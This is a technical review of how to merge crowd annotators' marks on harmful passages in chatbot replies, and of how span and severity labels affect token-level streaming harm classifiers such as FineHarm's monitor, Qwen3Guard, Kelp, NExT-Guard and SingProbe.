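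*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) lets an annotator's reliability depend on the text. One network predicts the correct label, and another predicts the probability *r* that an annotator is reliable on that text. The model assumes that a reliable annotator gives the correct label and that annotators otherwise pick at random. With two labels, an annotator with *r* = 0.6 is right 80% of the time, because half of the random picks are also right.

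They tested this on simulated annotators, including "narrow experts" who were always right about one category and often wrong about the rest, and on real labels from 164 people who judged whether one sentence followed from another. The method predicted the correct labels better than the methods they compared it with. But the labels covered whole texts rather than spans. The two networks were also so hard to train from scratch that they first had to learn from the results of a simpler method. A small team would do better to estimate one sensitivity for each broad category of harm.

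### Word order and clause boundaries

A voxel inside an organ usually has neighbours inside the organ. The same is true of words in a harmful instruction, which is normally several words long. But an instruction usually starts and ends with a clause or sentence, whereas an organ's outline can pass through any voxel. STAPLE's optional smoothing does not take into account where sentences end.

Nguyen, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregating and Predicting Sequence Labels from Crowd Annotations*, add word order to the older Dawid–Skene model, which has the same form as STAPLE. Their method, HMM-Crowd, uses a hidden Markov model, in which each word's true label depends on the label of the word before it. The probability of a whole sequence of true labels *h*, together with the words and the annotators' labels, is the product over all words of

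*P*(*h*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁) × *P*(wordᵢ | *h*ᵢ) × Πⱼ *P*(label from annotator *j* | *h*ᵢ).

The last factor is the familiar one for reliability. The other two express how spans continue and which words tend to occur in them.

To see the effect of word order, suppose a span continues after each of its words with probability 0.9, and a new span starts after 1% of unmarked words. For a word between two words that are certainly in a span, the model compares 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for marking it with 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for leaving it unmarked. The votes would have to be more than 800 to 1 against the word to leave a gap there. If only the previous word is in a span, the values are 0.09 and 0.099, so where the span ends depends mostly on the votes and the word itself. If neither neighbour is in a span, the odds are about 980 to 1 against marking the word. The model estimates these probabilities from the data,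 so it would penalise single-word spans less in a dataset full of slurs.

The factor for the words themselves is risky when the labels mark harm. If most harmful spans in a dataset contain swearwords, the model will be more likely to mark clauses with swearwords as harmful and less likely to mark a politely worded recipe for toxic gas.

Simpson and Gurevych's method, BSC-seq, also models how each annotator draws boundaries. It converts the annotators' marks into word labels, with B for the first word of a span, I for later words in it and O for words outside. The probability of an annotator's label depends on the true label and on the label the annotator gave the previous word. An annotator who tends to mark overly long spans is likely to label a word I after another I, even when the true label is O. The method also rules out impossible sequences, such as an O followed directly by an I.

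They compared the methods on three tasks, each with about five or six workers per document. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Only exact spans count as correct in the names and arguments tasks, while partial matches earn credit in the patients task.

| Method | Names in news | Patients in medical abstracts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 67.3 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | 65.4 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
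| Dawid–Skene | 74.4 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| HMM-Crowd | 74.2 | 71.0 | 40.0 |
| BSC, ignoring the previous label | 75.8 | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| BSC-seq | 77.4 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

Majority voting did badly mainly because it missed spans. It missed 35% of the names, 42% of the patient descriptions and 25% of the arguments, compared with 13%, 27% and 5% for BSC-seq. But BSC-seq produced more false spans than majority voting, with 357 rather than 100 for names and 20 rather than 4 for arguments.

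Taking word order into account doesn't reliably improve results on its own, since HMM-Crowd beat Dawid–Skene on only one of these three tasks. Modelling each annotator's boundary habits helped on all three. The argument task is probably the closest to marking harmful passages, because arguments are long and people disagree about what counts as one. On that task, the best single worker did as well as BSC-seq, although a team would need reference answers to identify that worker. Its scores are also the least certain, because the test set has only 100 sentences.

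A simpler way to account for boundaries is to expand or trim marks to whole clauses before counting them, for example by treating a clause as marked if the annotator marked most of its words. This removes disagreements about whether to include a stray "then" or "you should". It also marks a whole clause when only one slur in it is offensive, so it suits dangerous instructions better than insults.

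### One harmful sentence in a long reply

A reply with one harmful sentence in fifty has a prevalence of 2%. At that prevalence, STAPLE did far worse than majority voting in He's simulated scans. Prevalence in text can easily be lower, because STAPLE needs many replies to estimate how reliable the annotators are, and most replies in ordinary traffic are safe. Pooling the unsafe reply with nine safe ones of the same length lowers the prevalence to 0.2%.

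The results on real text are more encouraging. Patient descriptions take up only about 14 words of each medical abstract, yet Dawid–Skene had a precision (the share of marked text that is correct) of 71% and a recall (the share of correct text that is marked) of 66%. Majority voting had 82% and 53%. Crowd workers miss a lot, so a method that accepts text with fewer marks can gain more in recall than it loses in precision. The workers' false marks probably also cluster on plausible phrases, while He's annotators scattered theirs over the whole background.

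Over-marking does happen on text, though. MACE, another method that estimates reliability, had a recall of 84% on the same abstracts but a precision of only 25%. It models an annotator's mistakes as random choices from that person's favourite labels. Majority voting would have been much better than MACE and slightly worse than Dawid–Skene, so a team has to compare a reliability model with majority voting on some text that experts have checked before choosing it.

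If a team runs STAPLE only on the disputed clauses, it has to pool many replies to learn much about each annotator.

### Enough marks per annotator

A scan can have thousands of voxels inside a lesion, so one image may be enough to estimate an expert's sensitivity. The cleaning reply has only two harmful clauses, so an annotator with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would mark both 64% of the time and appear to have perfect sensitivity.

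The standard error of an annotator's estimated sensitivity is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of harmful passages the annotator has seen. For *p* = 0.8, it is 0.09 after 20 passages and 0.04 after 100. These figures assume the team knows which passages are harmful, but STAPLE has to infer that too, which adds error. If 5% of replies contain one harmful passage each, an annotator must read about 2,000 replies to see 100.

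The crowdsourced datasets meet this condition better than most harm datasets. In Simpson and Gurevych's data, 47 annotators marked names in an average of about 630 documents each, and 312 annotators labelled an average of about 180 medical abstracts each. Even so, when the researchers simulated a project with very few labels, Dawid–Skene didn't beat majority voting.

More detailed models of annotators need more data. With the three labels B, I and O, HMM-Crowd estimates three numbers per annotator, Dawid–Skene a table of nine, and BSC-seq a table of 27. Nguyen and colleagues chose the three-number model because many workers provide few labels and most words belong to no span. HMM-Crowd and BSC-seq also both start from priors, so a worker with five annotations is treated as roughly average instead of perfect or useless.

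Better merging of labels doesn't always produce a better classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find patient descriptions in new abstracts, using either every worker's marks separately or the HMM-Crowd consensus. The F1 score was 68.3 with the separate marks and 68.8 with the consensus, a difference well within the margin of error. With 5,000 abstracts, the network apparently averaged out much of the noise by itself. On names, where only 400 articles had crowd labels, the separate marks gave 67.7 and the consensus 70.9.

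### Merging by distance

Some methods avoid most of these assumptions by comparing whole annotations. In Braylan and colleagues' method, the team supplies a distance measure for pairs of annotations, such as 1 minus the Dice score, and the method uses only the resulting distances. The same program can therefore merge text spans, translations, rankings or boxes drawn on photographs.

Their simplest method selects the annotation with the smallest average distance from the others. In the cleaning reply, it selects C's mask of clauses 6 to 8, which has an average distance of 0.29. The averages for the other masks are 0.32 for B, 0.34 for A, 0.44 for E and 0.54 for D. Another simple method ranks annotators over the whole dataset and, for each item, uses the annotation by the highest-ranked person who annotated it. A more elaborate model combines the two ideas by estimating each annotator's ability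 from the distances.

Selection always returns a mask that an annotator drew, so it never produces fragments, but the result can't be better than the best of those masks. If two annotators mark the first step of the dangerous recipe and three others each mark a different later step, selection returns only the first step. Merging can build a mask that nobody drew, so it could in principle cover several of the steps.

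Braylan and colleagues merge boxes by combining their corners, and a span's start and end could be combined the same way. In the cleaning reply, the median start is clause 6 and the median end is clause 8. With several spans per reply, a program would first have to match A's spans to B's.

Their general methods matched or beat specialised ones on many real datasets. Whether weighting annotators helped depended heavily on how many people labelled each item and on the mix of good and bad workers. *Truth Discovery in Sequence Labels from Crowds* (Sabetpour, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) presents a more specialised alternative that combines workers' reliability with the dependencies between neighbouring labels. Neither project tested its methods on harmful spans.

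### Hallucinations in fourteen languages

The largest effort to record what share of annotators marked each span of chatbot text is Mu-SHROOM, a competition to find hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports 2,618 submissions from 43 teams and high disagreement among the annotators.

Every stretch of text that at least one annotator marked has a soft label, a probability equal to the share of annotators who marked it. It gets a hard label only if more than half of them did. The possible probabilities depend on the number of annotators. Three annotators can produce only thirds, and a probability of 0.2 requires at least five.

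The organisers gave each system two scores. For hard labels, they divided the number of characters that the predicted and reference spans shared by the number that appeared in either. Scored this way, a system that returned clauses 6 and 7 of the cleaning reply would score 2/3 against the majority's clauses 6 to 8, assuming clauses of equal length. For soft labels, they computed the Spearman correlation between the system's probabilities and the vote shares.

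Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. A system that returned exactly half of every vote share would get a perfect score, even though its 0.3 would mean that 60% of people had marked the text. The score therefore measures how well a system ranks passages by the share of people who marked them, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated. A safety team that wants to act on a particular share, such as 0.4, would need another measure.

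*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), from the team that won in the most languages, describes a three-stage system that uses language models to retrieve relevant context, identify false content in the answer and map that content back to spans. The team also merged the outputs of several systems as if each were an annotator. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes giving several language models different roles to imitate a crowd. Such annotators are cheap, but they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people. The CCNU team named better handling of disagreement and the severity of hallucinations as future work.

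Mu-SHROOM shows that a large project can collect vote shares on spans and score systems against them. It didn't compare ways of merging the annotators' labels, but this would be possible because the published data include annotator IDs, according to the Spanish evaluation portal ODESIA (2025). The series has since moved on to models that describe images, as Vazquez, Sinha and Li (2026) report in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*.

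### A procedure for five annotators

With five people marking each reply, the evidence supports counting marks and spending the remaining effort on severe harms.

1. Each annotator works alone, gives a verdict on the whole reply, marks harmful clauses and grades them. A top grade needs a short written reason.
2. Before merging, the team sends every clause with at least one top grade, but no majority for it, to a reviewer who knows the subject.
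3. For all other clauses, the team stores the vote share and the individual grades. If it needs a hard mask, it takes the majority vote.
4. If most annotators call the reply unsafe but the mask is empty, the team keeps the verdict and checks whether several clauses are harmful only together.

A majority cut-off works well when annotators miss little, but a lower cut-off can be better when they miss more. If each of five annotators has only a 60% chance of marking a harmful clause, requiring three marks catches 68% of harmful clauses, while requiring two catches 91%. If each annotator wrongly marks 1% of harmless clauses, requiring two marks wrongly flags about one harmless clause in a thousand. A team can tell roughly which case applies by testing its annotators on a few hundred clauses with known answers.

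The second step is needed because a majority rule can discard the most important mark. Suppose 100 of 100,000 clauses contain a severe hazard that each annotator has only a 30% chance of recognising, perhaps because doing so requires some knowledge of chemistry. Each annotator also wrongly gives the top grade to 0.2% of harmless clauses, and all errors are independent.

| Top grades out of five | Severe hazards | Harmless clauses |
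|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 98,905 |
| One | 36 | 991 |
| Two | 31 | 4 |
| Three or more | 16 | 0 |

In this example, a majority vote finds 16 of the 100 hazards. Reviewing the clauses with one or two top grades finds another 67 and requires checking about 1,060 clauses, or 1% of the text. Lone dissenters are wrong about 28 times for every time they are right, so their marks shouldn't enter the mask automatically, but they are too useful to discard.

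STAPLE won't recover a clause that only one annotator marked, because a large background helps only clauses with at least two marks. Nguyen and colleagues give an example where other methods did recover a minority's marks. Two of five workers marked a description of child patients, and the other three marked nothing. Dawid–Skene recovered part of the correct span, and HMM-Crowd recovered a longer part. But in that example two workers had marked the span, and the dataset was large enough to estimate the workers' reliability.

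If the dissent is about a fact, such as whether the two products give off a toxic gas, the reviewer should settle the question, and that answer should override the vote. If the dissent is about values, the reviewer has nothing to correct, and the team should keep the vote share as it is.

### A procedure for thirty annotators

The suitable methods depend on whether "thirty annotators" means a pool from which about five people mark each reply, or thirty people who all mark the same replies.

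When annotators come from a pool, some replies will get a careful group and others a careless one, so it is worth estimating each annotator's reliability. The team should mix the groups so that each annotator shares replies with many others, and include some replies with known answers. It can then fit a sequence model such as BSC-seq to the whole dataset and compare it with majority voting on a sample that experts have checked. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 checked abstracts for this, half of them for tuning. If the model isn't clearly better, the team should use majority voting. Severe marks go to a reviewer, as they do with five annotators.

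A pool also lets the team assign more annotators to some replies than to others. Simpson and Gurevych simulated a project that repeatedly requested more annotations for the documents whose labels were least certain, and BSC-seq made the best use of them. To label harm, the team could start with perhaps three people per reply and add more where they disagree. Replies with a severe mark should get extra readers even if the first three agree.

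If the team wants soft labels for training, it can average the labels from several methods instead of choosing one. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compared eight ways of making soft labels on four language and vision tasks. Averaging the labels from different methods performed consistently across the tasks and improved classifiers' uncertainty estimates in most settings.

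STAPLE adds little when all thirty people mark every reply, because with that many annotators it behaves like a low cut-off on the vote share. The team might as well choose the cut-off itself. The vote shares are also more precise with thirty annotators than with fewer. For a true share of 0.6, the standard error is 0.09 with thirty independent annotators and 0.22 with five. The team should publish the shares by group as well as overall, since thirty people with similar views give a precise estimate of what people like them think, which may differ from what others think.

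Adding annotators makes a majority rule worse at finding hazards that most people don't recognise, because a larger sample makes it more likely that most annotators will miss them. In the example with a 30% chance of recognition, a majority vote among thirty annotators would find fewer than one of the 100 hazards, compared with 16 for a vote among five.

Reviewing every clause with only one top grade would now take a lot of work, because about 5,700 of them would be harmless. Requiring at least two top grades sends about 270 clauses to the reviewer, including practically all of the 100 hazards. A single top grade should still be reviewed when it depends on knowledge that only one person in the group has. If the only chemist among thirty annotators marks a clause and explains which gas it would produce, the reviewer should see it even though the other twenty-nine found nothing wrong.

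## What span labels and grades do for harm classifiers

Once a team has merged its annotators' marks, it can train a harm classifier on them. In published experiments, this training clearly helps the classifier stop a harmful response sooner, while the chatbot is still writing, but does little or nothing to make its verdicts on whole responses more accurate. Some newer classifiers locate harmful passages well even though their training data had no marked passages.

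### Highlights as attention targets

*HateXplain* (2020), by Binny Mathew and colleagues, is an early example of training a classifier on words that people highlighted. The dataset has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted words to support their decisions. The researchers averaged the highlights into a vote share for each word and used these shares as targets for the classifier's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to its output. The classifier still gave one label per post, and the highlights guided only its attention.

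According to *MFTCXplain* (2025), the highlights improved performance and reduced bias, and classifiers on the dataset reached an F-score of 0.69. The labels make small improvements hard to interpret. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.42 for the annotators' verdicts and 0.49 for their highlights. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that a newer attention-trained classifier had apparently got wrong. They found problems in 335 of them, or 17% of the 1,922 test posts. The true share could be higher, because they didn't review posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

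### From token scores to a verdict

A token-level classifier scores each token in a response instead of giving the whole response one score. A language model processes the response and produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. A small added layer turns each hidden state into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function, usually cross-entropy, measures how far each score is from the token's label, and the classifier is adjusted to reduce the average loss. The labels are normally 0 or 1, but the same loss also works with vote shares, the fraction of annotators who marked each token as harmful.

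Since each score depends only on the text so far, the classifier can score a response while the chatbot writes it. A classifier that scores whole texts has to reprocess the response from the beginning at each check. If it checks a 1,024-token response after every 32 tokens, it processes 16,896 tokens in total, while a token-level classifier processes 1,024.

The simplest way to turn token scores into a verdict is to block the response if any token's score exceeds a threshold. This rule causes many false alarms in long responses. If each token in a harmless 300-token response has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the errors are independent, the classifier will block 26% of such responses. Requiring at least four flagged tokens would reduce this to 0.03%. Real errors tend to cluster, for example around a sensitive word, so the improvement will be smaller in practice. The streaming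 classifiers in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* require two flagged tokens in a row.

### FineHarm's labels

*From Judgment to Interference* contains the most detailed experiment with token labels on chatbot responses. Its dataset, FineHarm, has 29,082 pairs of prompts and responses, with 12,837 harmful responses. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced the sentence and token labels automatically, starting with 43,628 responses that already had response-level labels. A language model split the responses into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it had none. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful.

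If clause 6 of the cleaning reply were "Combine the products in a small bucket", the program would mark "combine", "products", "small" and "bucket" as harmful. It would give "products" the opposite label in a sentence about where to store the products. The labels also have no grades, so the nouns in a mild insult count as much as the nouns in instructions for making a toxic gas.

The dataset is probably easier to classify than ordinary chatbot traffic. The final version leaves out only 9% of the harmful responses first collected but 45% of the harmless ones, presumably because the language model had flagged a sentence in them. Its instructions were to label "sensitive" sentences as harmful too, so the missing responses probably include a lot of harmless text about dangerous subjects, which classifiers often misjudge.

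The researchers chose the content-word rule after comparing it with two alternatives. One marked the words that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make a response harmless. The other marked tokens whose likelihood differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was 97.9 with content words, 92.8 with deletions and 89.9 with likelihoods. But these scores are for whole responses, so they don't show which method marked the right words. Labels that follow a simple grammatical rule may just be easier to learn.

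### The Streaming Content Monitor

The classifier trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor, has two outputs during training. One scores each token, and the other scores the whole response from the hidden state of its last token. The loss combines three parts:

*L* = α × *L*(tokens) + (1 − α) × *L*(response) + β × *L*(logic)

The first two parts are ordinary cross-entropy losses, and α and β set how much each part counts. The third part links the two outputs. If *r* is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and *m* is the highest token score, then

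*L*(logic) = −ln(1 − *r* + *r* × *m*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.2, this loss is 1.27, because the classifier rates the response as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. If *m* rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. When *r* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. The logic loss therefore pushes the classifier to flag at least one token in a harmful response but does almost nothing to stop it from flagging tokens in a safe one, so the token labels have to prevent those false alarms.

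After training, the researchers removed the whole-response output. The monitor stops a response once it has flagged *k* tokens, and the researchers used validation data to choose *k* = 4 for all three model sizes. Increasing *k* from 1 to 10 raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The table shows macro F1 for the monitor and for ordinary classifiers based on the same Qwen2.5 models. The ordinary classifiers were trained on complete responses and tested on both complete and unfinished ones.

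| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, complete text | Ordinary classifier, unfinished text | Monitor | Monitor without logic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 | 96.1 |

The monitor was no more accurate than a good classifier that read the complete response. It scored slightly lower than the full-response classifier at the two smaller sizes. At 7 billion parameters it scored almost five points higher, but probably because something went wrong in training the full-response classifier of that size, which scored below both smaller ones despite having the same training data. None of the monitors matched the full-response classifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

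On unfinished text, the monitor was 7 to 19 points better than the ordinary classifiers. Part of this gain must come from the monitor's training on unfinished text, which the ordinary classifiers did not have. A fair test of the token labels would train a second monitor on the same unfinished text with only response-level labels.

The closest test in the paper sets α to 0, which removes the loss on token labels. This led to frequent false alarms, and the researchers conclude that response-level information isn't enough. But in this test only the logic loss trains the token scores, and it barely penalises false alarms. The result is therefore weak evidence against better ways of using response-level labels.

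Removing the logic loss lowered macro F1 by 0.9, 5.4 and 1.3 points at the three model sizes. The 5.4-point drop, at 1.5 billion parameters, is so much larger than the others that chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

The gain in speed is clearer, as the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and more than 80% within the first 30%. It still has to read harmless responses to the end. These figures also don't show whether the monitor stopped in the right place. If the harm starts 40% of the way through a response and the monitor stops it at 18%, the test still counts the verdict as correct, even though the monitor reacted to harmless text.

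### Onsets from simulated continuations

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the Qwen Team's streaming classifiers, which also learn from machine-made token labels, but these labels mark only where harm begins. To find that point, several language models continue an unsafe response from each of its tokens. If a safety classifier judges at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate. Another model then judges the text up to that token without guessing what comes next. The team marks the first token that both checks flag as the start of the harm.

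The second check is important because a language model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. The method also takes a lot of computing, since ten continuations per token would mean 3,000 continuations for a 300-token response.

The streaming classifiers scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower on English responses than the versions that read the complete text. To test the streaming classifiers' timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses. The first flag was in that sentence 86% of the time. The team had discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed, so this test probably leaves out the cases where the start of the harm is hardest to locate. A high hit rate is also easy to achieve if most responses are harmful from the first sentence.

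### Learning from response-level labels

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a streaming classifier without token labels. The classifier reads the hidden states of the chatbot it protects and keeps a running memory of signs of risk. It has 20 million trainable parameters and adds less than half a millisecond of delay per token.

The loss makes up for the missing token labels with assumptions about how harm develops:

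- The last ten tokens should match the label of the whole response.
- The first ten tokens should count as harmless.
- Scores should change as little as possible from one token to the next.
- The predicted harm should not fall once it has risen.

The second assumption is wrong for a response that opens with a threat, but it holds for the many harmful responses whose first ten tokens are only an introduction. The fourth assumption makes the classifier treat everything after the onset as harmful, as onset labels do.

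Li and colleagues tested the new loss on chatbots' responses to prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset. With an ordinary loss, a classifier with the memory had an F1 of 0.84 when only the last token counted and 0.51 when any flagged token was enough to block a response. The any-token rule blocks every response that the last-token rule does, so its lower score must come from false alarms. The new loss raised the any-token F1 to 0.83 and left the last-token F1 almost unchanged, so it made early decisions more reliable without making the final verdict more accurate. In a simpler classifier without the memory, the new loss lowered the any-token F1 from 0.50 to 0.41.

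### Reading an existing classifier

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, look for harmful tokens inside a classifier that already judges whole responses. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a set of safe and unsafe responses, they record how strongly each feature responds to its strongest token. They then score the feature:

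score = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

If a feature averages 5 in unsafe responses and 1 in safe ones, and both standard deviations are 1, its score is 2. The method typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. A token's risk is the sum of its activations on these features, each multiplied by the feature's score. Choosing the features requires labels for whole responses but not for individual tokens.

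NExT-Guard's average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming classifier, a version of Qwen3Guard. The lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 63.7. Averaged over the other two datasets, NExT-Guard was 1.6 points behind.

NExT-Guard's lead over Qwen3Guard on prompts also seems to depend on how the comparison treats Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts. Fang and colleagues report an average of 83.8 for Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter streaming version, which is close to its score when those verdicts count as safe. When they count as unsafe, its scores in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* average 90.7 on the same three prompt datasets, almost the same as NExT-Guard's 90.8.

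Fang and colleagues compared where each classifier stopped a response with where the harmful text began. Annotators marked the harmful tokens in 300 responses, and the first marked token counted as the beginning. NExT-Guard's stopping points had roughly the same distribution as these first marked tokens. Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop earlier, before the harmful text appeared.

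The paper's explanation is that token-level training makes classifiers react to isolated words. This is plausible for the monitor, because FineHarm marks every noun in a harmful sentence. But the three classifiers also differ in other ways, and the sample includes only responses with harmful passages that were easy to locate. Even when the distributions match, a classifier may have stopped individual responses at the wrong point. The paper also lists Kelp among the classifiers with token-level labels, although Li and colleagues trained it only on response-level labels.

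### A test with safe openings

A team at Ant Group examined FineHarm's token labels by hand and found "substantial noise", but their paper, *SingProbe Technical Report*, gives no error rate. The team also pointed out that most unsafe responses in existing datasets become harmful near the start. A classifier can therefore do well on them by reacting to the user's question or to the first suspicious word.

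To prevent this, the team built SingStreamBench, which has 210 manually checked examples, and a larger version with 2,428. Some examples combine a harmful question with a safe refusal. Others move from a harmless opening to a safe ending, or put background information and disclaimers before the harmful part. The hardest type mixes one harmful question with up to three harmless ones, so a classifier has to leave several safe answers unflagged and flag the harmful one when it begins.

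The report also compares four ways of training a token-level classifier on the same data, with the same underlying chatbot and the same classifier design. All four use only response-level labels. The simplest gives every token the label of its response and counts all tokens equally. CC++, the team's reproduction of a method from Anthropic, gives more weight to tokens that the classifier already scores as risky. The third method is Kelp. The fourth, SingProbe, also favours risky tokens, but only once the scores differ enough to be informative:

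weight of a token ∝ exp(β × score / *T*)

Here β rises from 0 to 1 as the scores spread out, and *T* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. All tokens count equally when β is 0. With β at 1 and *T* at 0.2, a token scored 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scored 0.1. In an unsafe response, most of the training signal therefore goes to the harmful passage and little to the harmless opening. In a safe response, high scores are false alarms, so the extra weight helps to remove them.

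The table below reports token-level AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last row is the strict version of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming classifier.

| Training method | Verdict on complete responses: mean F1 | SingStreamBench: token-level AUC | FineHarm: token-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
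| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| CC++ | 0.865 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Kelp | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming) | 0.849 | 0.868 | 0.955 |

Favouring risky tokens clearly helps the classifier locate harm. SingProbe's version has little advantage over CC++, which scores slightly higher on the larger set of 2,428 examples (0.934 against 0.929). Kelp is good at judging complete responses but worse at finding where the harm begins. All five scores on FineHarm are within 0.01 of each other, possibly because its labels are noisy or because the harm in its responses often starts early.

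### Are token labels needed?

Given enough examples, a classifier can learn from response-level labels which passages are harmful, because harmless text appears in both safe and unsafe responses. Advice about brushes and rinsing appears in many safe responses about cleaning, while instructions to mix the two products appear almost only in unsafe ones.

Response-level labels give a classifier no reason to treat harmless text as harmless when it appears mainly in dangerous replies, as "Here is the method, step by step" might. A human mark that starts after the phrase would provide that reason. Rare harms are another problem, because a handful of examples may share many irrelevant words. Span labels are most likely to be useful in these cases.

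For common harms, the results make it hard to justify marking every training response. Good human marks might still help, since none of these experiments trained a classifier on them. Comparing SingProbe with Qwen3Guard doesn't show whether they would, because the two differ in both training data and underlying model.

Human marks are better used for testing classifiers than for training them. The Qwen Team, Fang and colleagues, and the team at Ant Group needed them to measure whether a classifier stopped in the right place. Their hand-marked or hand-checked sets contain between 210 and 813 responses, a small fraction of what training would need.

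### Severity levels in training

*BingoGuard*'s experiments don't support the claim in its abstract that severity levels significantly improve the detection of harmful responses. Yin and colleagues trained two models with and without the task of predicting severity. They also tested earlier versions from before they replaced some training responses with harder ones.

| Model | Training | F1 on three public datasets | Detection rate on their own test |
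|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No severity task | 84.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before harder examples | 82.1 | 75.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | Full | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | No severity task | 83.1 | 76.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | Before harder examples | 81.8 | 75.7 |

Leaving out severity changed results by at most 0.4 points, and results were slightly better without it in three of the four comparisons. Harder examples helped more, especially for the larger model. To create those examples, the team trained separate generators to write responses at each severity level, then looked for responses from levels 2 to 4 that an early classifier had misclassified as safe. The levels may have helped by making the training data more varied, even though predicting them didn't improve detection. A control trained on equally hard responses written without levels would show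 whether the levels were necessary.

The severity task is also a weak test of human grades. It had only 2,600 training examples, compared with 16,722 for the yes-or-no verdict on responses, and each example's label was the severity level its generator was supposed to write. People checked the small sets used to train the generators, but not these 2,600 labels.

Learning both tasks did improve severity prediction. The classifier's F1 score for severity was 78.4 when it also learned yes-or-no verdicts, and 69.3 when it learned only severity. GPT-4o, given five examples, scored 54.3. An operator who needs severity scores would therefore do better to train on both kinds of label.

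Grades in a test set also show which harms a classifier misses. In Yin and colleagues' test, WildGuard, an older classifier, detected 50% of level 2 responses and 86% of level 3 responses, while their own classifier detected 75% and 95%. A single detection rate would not have shown that the improvement was largest on milder harms.

### The middle label

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label gives better results at first sight. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares a 4-billion-parameter classifier trained with this label to one trained without it, on seven sets of prompts and seven sets of responses. The strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and the loose mode counts them as safe. These averages come from the scores in the report:

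| Classifier | Prompts: mean F1 | Responses: mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the middle label | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| With it, always strict | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| With it, always loose | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| With it, better mode for each dataset | 89.4 | 83.4 |

On prompts, the middle label helps only if the operator can choose the right mode for each dataset. The loose mode scored 80.9 on ToxicChat, whose labels are permissive, compared with 71.1 for the classifier without the label. The strict mode scored 90.9 on Aegis, whose labels are stricter, compared with 86.1. Like grades, the label lets the classifier adapt to different policies, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. Choosing the mode after seeing the test results also overstates the gain for an operator who has to choose in advance.

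On responses, the strict mode scored one point higher on average. Most of that gain comes from one set of reasoning written by language models, where the score rose from 77.1 to 82.5. Without that set, the gain is 0.2 points.

### Hard and soft labels

Vote shares might help where severity levels did not. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) directly compares three classifiers on HateXplain's verdicts. One trains on the majority vote, another trains on the vote shares, and the third has a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who labelled at least 50 training posts. The labels apply to whole posts, so the comparison can't show whether vote shares on spans are useful.

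Results from other subjects suggest that the choice between hard and soft labels depends on how a team measures success. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares the two for recognising emotions in text. Hard labels gave the highest F1, while soft labels gave probabilities that better matched the annotators' uncertainty. A safety team that only needs to block or allow a response might therefore prefer hard labels, and a team that sends disputed cases to human reviewers might prefer soft ones.

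*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on vote shares with training on individual votes one at a time. For image labels, individual votes worked better when each image had only a few annotations, and the two methods did equally well with the full set of votes. If this also holds for text, a project with three annotators per response should keep their separate marks instead of storing only the average.

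### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare spans marked and graded by humans with yes-or-no response labels at equal cost. HateXplain has human highlights but no severity grades, FineHarm has neither, and BingoGuard's severity levels apply to whole responses.

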